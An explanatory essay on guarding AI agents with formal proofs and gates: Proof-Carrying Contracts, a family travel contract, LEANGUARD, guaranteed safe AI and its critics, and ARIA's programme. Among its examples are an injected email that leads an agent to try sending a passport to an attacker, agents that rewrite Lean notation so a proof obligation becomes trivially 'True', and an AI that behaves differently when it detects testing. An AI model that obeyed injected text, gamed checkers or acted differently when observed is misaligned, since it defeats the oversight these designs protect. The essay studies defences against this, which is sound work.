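Memory doesn't help if the rules are wrong, and long policies are easy to get wrong. The policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exceptions. The developers therefore state what must never happen in any sequence of actions and have a language model write a proof in Lean that the policy prevents it. The proof is by induction on the sequence. In the budget example, it would show that the total starts within the limit and that no permitted action can take it over. If the proof fails, the model looks for a sequence that breaks the policy. This answers the objection well for any harm that somebody has thought to state. But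 most systems still check single actions, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds none that reliably ensures the safety of whole tasks at scale.

Some violations can't be detected from any single run, even if the gate records every action in it. Suppose an agent negotiates prices, and its offers must not depend on how much budget the department has left. It offers a supplier 1,200 euros when the department has 1,300 left, but would have offered 850 if the department had 900 left. Each offer is harmless by itself, and only comparing them shows that the agent is using the secret balance.

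This rule fails Schneider's first condition because it compares runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a gate which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of such a rule. A run always agrees with itself, so every run is compliant when taken alone, and a gate that never flags a compliant run can't flag anything. They also had nine language models judge the individual actions in one such example. The models approved almost all of the actions, but detected the problem when given both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

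One option is to enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every offer once the agent has seen the balance. This is safe, but it also blocks offers that don't depend on the balance. Another option is to run the agent several times with different balances and compare its offers. Language model output is partly random, so a difference between two offers is weak evidence that the balance affected them, and even many runs give only statistical evidence.

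Pandey and colleagues also mention an older method, which runs a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy. In the department, the copy that writes to suppliers would never receive the balance, so its offers couldn't depend on the balance. The gate would still have to check the budget before each payment, and it shouldn't report a refusal to that copy, because that would reveal that the money had run short.

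## Requiring a proof with each action

Whoever writes the rules for a gate has to work out in advance which calls could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car. Stating that the car must not crash is much easier than listing every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to a crash. In their framework, Proof-Carrying Contracts, the parties only have to state what must always hold and describe what each tool can do. The gate uses this information to derive a *proof obligation*, the exact statement that the agent must prove before a given call may run.

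The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, which is both a sandbox and the gate. The Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. The agent reasons, calls a tool and reads the result as usual, but attaches a Lean proof to each call. It never has to prove that its whole plan is correct, and a separate prover may write the proofs. If the Airlock rejects a proof, it returns the reason, much as a compiler returns an error message, and the agent can then repair the proof or try something else.

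### The statement the agent has to prove

A *state* s lists the facts that matter to the contract, such as the money already committed. C(s) means that s satisfies every clause. The agent sees only part of the state, View(s). Each tool has a *model* D(i, s, s′), which holds if calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′ at any moment during the call, whatever the outside service returns.

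A call is *admissible* in state s if the model allows at least one outcome and every outcome it allows satisfies the clauses. With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", this is

A(i, s) = ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)).

Without the first half, a call the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no outcomes that could break a clause.

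The agent knows its view v but not the full state, so it has to prove

∀s (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ⇒ A(i, s)).

The call must be admissible in every state that satisfies the clauses and that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the budget is 2,000 euros and the agent can't see how much is left. In one of the possible states nothing is left, so the agent can't prove that any paid booking is admissible. If it can see that at least 1,000 euros remain, it can prove that a booking of up to 1,000 euros is admissible without learning the exact balance.

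The clauses must also hold in the middle of a call. Suppose the agent has committed 1,900 euros and tries to exchange a 500-euro room for a 450-euro one, using a tool that books the new room before cancelling the old one. The total would end at 1,850 euros but would briefly reach 2,350, so the agent can't prove the obligation.

Facts may also change while the agent is looking for a proof. In the meantime the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, in which it reads the state again and then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The agent chooses how many of these steps, n, its proof will allow for, and its request lapses if more than n go by. Let Wₙ(s, s₁) mean that at most n control steps could lead from s to s₁. The full obligation is

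∀s, s₁ (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ Wₙ(s, s₁) ⇒ A(i, s₁)),

where s and s₁ range over states in which the contract is in force.

Suppose a relative can also spend from the budget, at most 50 euros during each control step and 50 during a booking. If the committed total is 900 euros, a proof that allows for six control steps must reserve 350 euros for the relative's spending, so the agent can book a room for at most 750. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof but reduces the amount it can spend.

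The control step needs its own margin. In another example from Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget, and the clauses reserve enough money to pay for the jobs while they shut down. If the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 1 euro a minute and a shutdown takes up to 5 minutes, the control step can wait another 10 minutes only if the bill so far is at most 85 euros. The wait and the shutdown could add up to 15 euros.

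As in proof-carrying code, the agent can't choose the statement it must prove, because the Airlock forms it. Even if the statement's text is fixed, it can be unsafe if the agent can change what the symbols mean. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation. An agent can use this trick to turn the required statement into "True" and then prove that. The Airlock can prevent this by building the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

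### The travel contract

A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency. The two sides agree on three clauses:

- Commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a model and prompt that both sides fix when they sign.
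- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.

In symbols, the state satisfies the clauses if

spent ≤ 2,000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀h ∈ booked (rating(h) ≥ 7).

The Airlock also holds 300 euros in *escrow*. The family has deposited this money to pay the agency, and it doesn't count towards the budget. The agency earns it by securing the visa and confirmed bookings for all three nights. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

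Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book a room there for 260 euros. The booking tool's model includes an outcome where the booking succeeds, which would break the rating clause because the hotel has no rating yet. The obligation is therefore false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first verdict.

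Hotel Aurora has a rating of 8, and the agent asks to book it for the first night for up to 900 euros. The hotel may accept, decline or answer late. In every case, the committed total is at most 900 euros, the rating is high enough and the passport is not shared. These outcomes all satisfy the clauses, so the agent can prove the obligation and the Airlock makes the booking.

Two more nights at 500 euros each would bring the total to 1,900. A gate that capped each night at 600 euros would also protect the budget, but it would block the Aurora. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test. Given the same models and view, it admits every call that any other rule limited to safe calls would admit.

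This argument for proofs is weaker than it seems, because a gate that kept a running total would also accept the Aurora. A program could check all three clauses without the agent's help by comparing a few recorded numbers and names. Proofs become necessary when no program can decide every obligation or when deciding takes too long, and neither is close to being true of the family's contract.

Next, the agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport at x@visa.io. The agent accepts the claim and tries to send the passport. In one possible outcome x@visa.io receives the document, which would break the passport clause, so the agent can't prove the obligation and the Airlock refuses the call. The Airlock does this without identifying the email as an attack, and it would refuse the same call if the agent had mistyped the consulate's address. The agent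 also can't leak the passport another way, because it never sees the contents and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

As in the tests of FORGE, an injected message could still get the agent to book an overpriced room, in this case at any hotel with a high enough rating.

The agent also claims its fee too early. The designers gave the settlement tool a model with no outcomes unless the trip is fully booked and the visa granted, so a premature claim fails the first half of the admissibility test. After the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the work is complete, and the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros. The family can't veto the payment, so the contract protects the agency as well.

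### Commitment and completion

The commitment theorem guarantees that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It rests on four assumptions:

- The checker is sound.
- Each tool's model includes every state that a call can really produce, including changes that other people cause during the call. This property is *coverage*.
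- The control step puts the contract into force only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and afterwards keeps to them.
- The Airlock works as designed. It runs one operation at a time without gaps, records the state after each, and runs a call only once, within its window, after accepting a proof for that exact call.

The proof goes through the operations one by one. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and by assumption each control step preserves them. When the agent makes a call, the actual state is one the agent couldn't rule out, so the accepted proof applies to it. Every outcome in the model therefore satisfies the clauses. By coverage the real outcome is in the model, so the next operation also starts in a state that satisfies the clauses.

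The completion theorem adds three conditions. The settlement tool must require the goal. The control step must terminate the contract exactly when the state it reads meets one of the contract's termination conditions. Only the control and settlement routines may change the contract's status, and only as they finish. The contract can then end in at most one of three ways. It may never start, for example because the family hasn't paid the escrow. It may end in settlement, which can begin only if the goal holds. Or the control step may terminate it, because the deadline is near or the consulate has refused the visa.

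Despite its name, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone completes the trip. An agent that never finds an acceptable hotel doesn't break any clause of the contract. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock will at least begin settlement or termination by then, although a bank may still fail to carry out the transfer.

### From records to the world

Both theorems are about the state, which is only a set of records. The family cares about the money that leaves its account. Two further assumptions connect them. *Fidelity* means that the records remain a true description of the world throughout every operation. *Adequacy* means that if the records satisfy the clauses and describe the world truly, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified. If ρ(w, s) means that state s truly describes world w, adequacy is

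ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

Ciliberto and colleagues work this out for payments. Before it asks the payment provider to authorise a payment, the Airlock enters the payment's spending limit in a ledger, and it never removes an entry. The total the provider has authorised, u, therefore can't exceed the ledger's total, r. If the provider also keeps all charges, a, within the authorised limits, then

a ≤ u ≤ r ≤ 2,000.

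Fidelity fails if the provider adds a 20-euro fee on top of a limit, because the merchant can then take more than the ledger shows. It also fails if the Airlock waits for a receipt before making the entry, because money can then leave the account before it is recorded. The checker would not notice either problem. Adequacy fails if the family meant 2,000 euros to cover the whole trip but the ledger counts only hotels. The family could then overspend even though every record is true and every clause is satisfied.

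Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If a hotel confirms a room and later cancels it, "the hotel confirmed this room" is still true, but "the hotel is holding this room" is not.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's goals. But to justify them for every possible agent, the Airlock must isolate the agent so that it can affect the world only through calls the Airlock runs. If the agent had its own login to the payment account, every tool's model would have to include any payment the agent might make during the call. Some of those payments would exceed the budget, so the agent couldn't prove any call safe. With isolation, the agent controls only the calls it requests and the proofs it offers, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The family gets the same guarantee whether the agent is honest, hijacked or working for the hotel, and the family can change agents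 without examining the tools again.

The sandbox has to uphold this guarantee, and if a stranger hosts the Airlock, both parties rely on attested hardware to confirm which software is running. Secrets need separate protection because, if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sends it, including any private facts.

### Reusable capability modules

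Proving coverage and fidelity from scratch for each contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose *capability modules*. Each module packages the tools for one service with their models, an account of what the records mean, and proofs that hold under stated conditions. A payment module could include the ledger argument and serve many contracts with different budgets.

A module also describes what may happen while none of its tools is running. For example, a merchant may charge the account for an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that combined modules keep their guarantees if running one module's tools changes another module only in ways that module already allows for. This condition fails if the booking service can charge a saved card without going through the payment module.

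Developers can add tools that use several modules. For example, a tool might book a room, pay for it and record which payment belongs to which booking. The developers then have to show that the new record stays correct even when someone uses the older tools. They also have to check that the contract as a whole is adequate. If two payment modules each have a limit of 2,000 euros, the family could lose 4,000, so the contract needs a clause that limits the total.

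### Three other uses of "proof"

Three related proposals also use proofs, but none of them requires the agent to prove that its next action is safe. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a gate for financial agents. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, first translates a firm's policies into Lean, such as a rule that no trade may exceed 10 percent of the day's available capital. When the agent proposes a trade, a program called the orchestrator generates a statement that the trade complies, and Lean tries to prove that statement automatically. The agent doesn't have to write a proof, but the gate can approve only trades for which the automatic search succeeds.

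Rashie identifies the translation as the main weakness. If an attacker gets Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, Lean will accept a valid proof for a violation. The paper includes no evaluation of the system, and its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar. The promise that firms will become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" has no support.

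*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem about the gate in advance, so individual actions don't need their own proofs. The agents look for security flaws in a client's website. A contract sets the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden actions, the budgets, and who may receive the findings. The gate checks each action against these terms. In one example, the agent may send up to 10,000 requests to the client's domain. When a page there redirects it to a different domain with a similar name, the gate blocks the request to that domain.

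Lean has checked the theorem that every sequence of actions the gate lets through satisfies the contract, however the agent behaves. For this to hold, every relevant action must reach the gate before it happens, and the gate must record it correctly. The theorem doesn't cover information hidden in the contents of a permitted request, so a hijacked agent could still leak findings that way. David and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not solve agent alignment".

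In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a proof is a file of evidence about an action. It records what the agent proposed and assumed, who approved the action and what happened, so that an auditor can replay the decision. It also records whether the reviewer could have stopped the action or the system learned of it only afterwards. This is useful because an approval screen can give a false impression of control.

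Wang tested the system on 96 cases across four types of agent software. In every case it chose the expected response, such as allowing, reviewing or blocking the action, but the system's developer created the benchmark and keeps it private. On average, the system had only 52 percent of the receipts it expected, because some of the software can't report every stage of an action. A file of these receipts could help establish who was responsible if an agent overspent, but it doesn't prove before a payment is made that the payment is within the budget.

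### Whether agents can find the proofs

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, but they report no tests with agents, and the proofs in the travel example are only sketches. Nobody yet knows how often an agent would find the proof it needs before its window closes, or how much useful work it would finish. No procedure can decide every obligation expressible in Lean, so an agent may fail to prove that a safe call is safe. In that case the family's budget and passport remain protected, but the family may get its 300 euros back instead of a trip.

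Proving simple obligations shouldn't cause much delay. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate whose rules are written in Lean. They proved once that the program applying the rules follows their formal meaning, so the agent writes no proofs. In a separate experiment, they used Lean to search for permitted versions of calls that the gate had blocked. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units, for example, Lean can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40 and prove that the new payment complies. Lean repaired 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. These proofs concerned a single known state, while Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for every state the agent can't rule out.

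In the same study, agents completed 72.7 percent of simulated customer-service tasks without a strict gate and 70.9 percent with one that explained its refusals. In a second test, the gate let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Sankar and colleagues found no loss on the telecom tasks, which required no changes. In these tests, the loss of useful work depended mainly on whether the rules permitted what the task required. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, an agent could also fail because it could not find a proof for a permitted action.

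Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring completed tasks and refused calls alongside violations, so that a gate that refuses everything doesn't count as a success. They would also measure the work needed to write the contract and find the proofs, and test whether the clauses express what the parties intended. For example, a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The agent could then book an unusable trip with mismatched dates, supply a valid proof for every call, and still collect its fee.

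## Connecting the formal model to the world

The theorems about the travel contract concern records, so they protect the family only if those records are accurate. That is a modest assumption for a budget, but for a machine that drives through traffic or makes DNA, ensuring that the records are accurate is most of the problem.

Suppose a self-driving car can see 60 metres of clear road. Its designers assume that it starts to brake within half a second and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops within

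0.5v + v²/10

metres. At 22 metres per second, about 80 kilometres an hour, that is 59.4 metres, so the designers can prove that the car will stop before any stationary obstacle at the edge of its view. On an icy road, where it slows by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 132 metres. The proof is still valid, but the car crashes because the model was wrong about that road.

### Guaranteed safe AI

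*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs that make explicit how a safety guarantee depends on a model of the world. Each design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should be conservative, allowing more outcomes than can really occur.

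Any AI system, even a neural network that nobody understands, can qualify if the verifier has to approve each of its outputs.

The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier does more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

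| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
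| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 2: plain language that an AI system interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: a complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

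A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the tester at least knows how many of the possibilities remain unexamined. One system can mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a rough one of the people around it. The lean-zip theorem comes close to level 5 for the world model, since decompression has to restore the file whatever happens outside the computer.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. A car that drives a million miles without a failure is probably fairly safe, but a car that fails three times per million miles on average still has a 5 percent chance of passing that test. The result also applies only to similar conditions, which may change if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. A capable AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

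### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to AI that is both more capable than people and reliably under their control. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and simple hardware can check its proofs.

They want to build such checks into physical machines. A *provably compliant system* is hardware, software or even a social institution that provably meets a formal specification. For example, a computer chip would not run any program without an acceptable proof. If terrorists tried to make and spread a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. Secure hardware would also enforce rules about who could change the specifications.

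Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

The plan depends on their claim that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". This is most plausible for digital systems. They point out that it is easy to state the requirement that nobody may get into a computer without valid credentials. But they mention that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been correct, but it would have provided almost no security because the code was so easy to guess.

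### What the models leave out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software was free of certain programming faults, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

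Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require a model that simulates the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares demanding such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

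Even perfect rules would need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

Proofs about people's welfare also lack agreed premises. For example, people disagree about whether a genuine photograph is misinformation if it misleads because somebody posted it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague in the same way. Designers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable system that optimises against it will tend to find cases where the substitute doesn't match real harm. If a laboratory defines a dangerous sequence as one on a list, it creates an incentive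 to search for dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The machine may contain a defect or a back door that the proof doesn't cover, and a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson doubts that better AI will solve these problems in time, because AI helps most with finding proofs, while the difficulties lie mainly in modelling and measurement, which experts have already worked on for decades.

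*On Controllability of AI* (2020) also quotes, with approval, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is the weakest of these objections, because current theories are extremely accurate within the conditions where physicists have tested them, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

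### How far the replies go

Designers can often ask a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Proving this requires comparing sequences but not simulating a patient. But their paper also proposes an AI agent that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection to that proposal holds.

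Where prediction is impossible, a model can allow a range of outcomes. If the car's designers assume only that it slows by at least 2 metres per second every second, they can prove that it stops within 60 metres from about 52 kilometres an hour, on ice or on a dry road. They don't need to know how slippery the road is, but the car has to keep to that speed even on a dry road, where it could safely go faster.

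Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in the same way, by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes a pedestrian stepping out a metre in front of the car, no moving car meets the specification, but if the designers leave this behaviour out, the proof doesn't cover anyone who does it.

A guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, given that the model has held so far, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

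(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. A designer can strengthen it by approving the system for short periods and verifying it again each time. The formula still depends on a trustworthy value for ε, which nobody has for situations that have never occurred.

The remaining reply is to monitor the system and stop it when observations no longer fit the model. A car can measure how well its tyres grip and slow down when the grip falls below the assumed value. It can't switch off in traffic, so it needs a simpler backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and can bring it to a safe stop. Monitoring works only if it can detect that the model has failed before harm occurs.

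Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though doing so doesn't make them more accurate. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works while the defenders' model has to cover all of them, and the attacker's knowledge may be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

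Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson takes it to mean a failure rate of zero, and says the figures that engineers calculate for bridges and drones are estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound upper bound above zero. This makes their position easier to defend than Tegmark and Omohundro's, though a bound on physical harm is only as sound as the model behind it.

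### A payment, a car and a laboratory

Most of Dickson's objections don't apply to the department's payments. An account balance is whatever the bank's ledger records, so the gate can read the starting state exactly, and a transfer has only a few possible outcomes. Succinct proofs and attestation help establish which machine a proof describes, but they don't fully settle it.

Cars are harder, mainly because of other people and the car's own perception. Defining a collision is much easier than defining when a camera has correctly recognised a cyclist, so Dalrymple and colleagues would specify safety for the car as a whole. The proof must still rely on an assumption, drawn from tests, about how often the camera misses a cyclist. Dickson expects verification to help make cars safer but never to prove that they won't crash, which seems about right.

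In a biological laboratory, a machine that refuses every sequence on a fixed list is a realistic goal, as long as somebody also protects the machine against tampering. However, no available model supports a proof that a new sequence is harmless. Monitoring helps least here, because the first sign that the model was wrong may be a sick person, long after the product has left the laboratory. The list can serve as one safeguard, but experts have to judge unfamiliar orders.

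### Where verified systems broke

Even purely digital systems have a boundary with the world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and is supposed to give consistent answers even when messages arrive late.

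The team read the code, tested it under faulty conditions and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Finding zero bugs in these protocols is impressive because they are notoriously hard to implement, mature unverified systems have many bugs in them, and the team spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included them.

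Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Chapar's code relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but the network it used can lose and duplicate messages. A single lost message could hide an update from a server's users forever. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make servers crash or hang.

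One of the specification bugs could let an invoice agent pay a supplier twice. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the gap and didn't consider the requirement part of the property they had set out to prove.

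These bugs were in code that was typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of what the guarantees depended on. The team's testing tools, which focus on such boundaries, could detect 13 of the 16. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer. A developer can therefore gain a lot by verifying more of the boundary and thoroughly testing the rest.

Three research prototypes are too few to give a general bug rate, and the study concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere. Later evidence is limited but consistent with the study. Both bugs that an AI agent found in lean-zip were outside lean-zip's proofs. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, from the software testing company Antithesis, reports faults in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, even though Raft has a formal specification. Nobody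 had verified those programs, so the faults are evidence about the gap between a specification and ordinary code.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original 2024 plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine teams would develop these guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

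ARIA has since stopped the selection and moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop abilities that would soon arrive anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second round of physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, on problems that include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

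Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's documents describe funded work and plans, but no measured safety guarantee for a system in use. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Several of those projects have closed.

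The new focus moves the programme into the field where Dickson's objections are weakest, although ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to trouble with modelling. Verified software also held up in an earlier programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, when expert teams attacked real systems, including a helicopter. But Dickson also asked how a recipient can know that a proof concerns the system in question, and Ammann lists this question as unsolved. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

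### Assurance cases

Auditors can work from an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists the evidence and assumptions behind each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the foundations of such cases for the most advanced AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that in other safety-critical industries, developers must state every assumption in their risk calculations so that a regulator can challenge it. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues also want each remaining assumption recorded, along with who has agreed to answer for it.

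For the invoice agent, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| No approved payment takes recorded spending above 2,000 euros, for any fee up to 150 | Proved | The gate's developer |
| The bank never charges more than 150 euros | Assumed, from the bank's terms | The bank |
| Recorded spending matches the account | Checked against the bank's statement | The accountant |
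| Only the payment program can move money | Tested, otherwise assumed | The system administrator |
| The gate that is running is the one in the proof | Attested by hardware | The host and the chip's manufacturer |
| The 2,000-euro limit covers everything the department meant to limit | Judged | The head of department |

The table shows what to do when something changes. If the bank raises its maximum fee to 180 euros, the claim about the bank becomes false and the proof no longer covers the real fees. The payment of 1,150 euros that used to fit exactly could now bring the total to 2,030. The accountant has to tell the developer, who puts the new maximum into the specification, and the gate then blocks that payment.

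An assurance case can also combine probabilities. Suppose the gate and a separate spending limit at the bank each let through one excessive payment in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss one excessive payment in a million. The case has to justify that independence. If one employee typed the limit into both systems with an extra zero, neither would stop a payment of 15,000 euros.

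## Handling claims that cannot be proved, and what strictness costs

Only the head of department can judge the final claim in the invoice agent's assurance case, and the claim that the goods match their description also requires judgment. A gate that accepted only proofs would block every payment that depends on such a claim. This would keep the department from overspending, but its unpaid suppliers would stop delivering.

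### Four reasons for refusing a good action

A strict gate may refuse an action that would have done no harm, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state the requirement formally | "Book a hotel that suits the family" | A judgement in place of a proof |
| The model is too cautious | The bank usually charges 20 euros but the model allows for 150, so the gate blocks a payment of 1,250 | A narrower model, if the evidence supports it |
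| The prover finds no proof in time | A complicated payment plan is safe, but the request lapses before the agent can prove it | A better prover or more time |
| Evidence is missing | The accounting system is offline, so nothing confirms the 700 euros already spent | Waiting, or a second source |

Using less cautious assumptions in the model weakens the guarantee. If the developer lowers the maximum fee from 150 to 20 euros, the 1,250-euro payment goes through, but the proof no longer covers cases where the bank charges 150 euros.

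A gate should record why it refused, although it can't always determine the reason. A failed search for a proof looks the same whether the claim is false or the prover is weak. Missing evidence is easier to recognise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that returns "allowed", "violation" or, when its record of earlier steps is incomplete, "unknown". The gate blocks both violations and unknowns, but anyone investigating a refusal can see whether to suspect the agent or look for a missing record.

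### Searches that may never end

More computing power can't remove the third reason entirely. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Alan Turing's example, from 1936, is whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Somebody could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". H would be wrong about that program either way, so H can't exist.

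A contract might require every script the agent runs to finish eventually. No gate can decide this for all scripts, but there may be a short proof that a particular script finishes. A script that removes invoices from a list one by one, and adds none, must finish because the list keeps getting shorter. A checker only has to check each step of the proof, so it always reaches an answer. The contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues can therefore include this requirement.

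The agent still has to find the proof, and it may search forever. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system that has checkable proofs and covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Such statements are unlikely to come up in a travel budget, where an agent that finds no proof will usually have run out of time.

### A hotel that suits a family

The claim "This hotel suits a family" poses a different problem because, as stated, it is too vague to prove or refute. A designer has five options.

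| Option | What it guarantees | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent books no hotel on the strength of an unproved claim | The agent describes the booking as something the clause doesn't cover |
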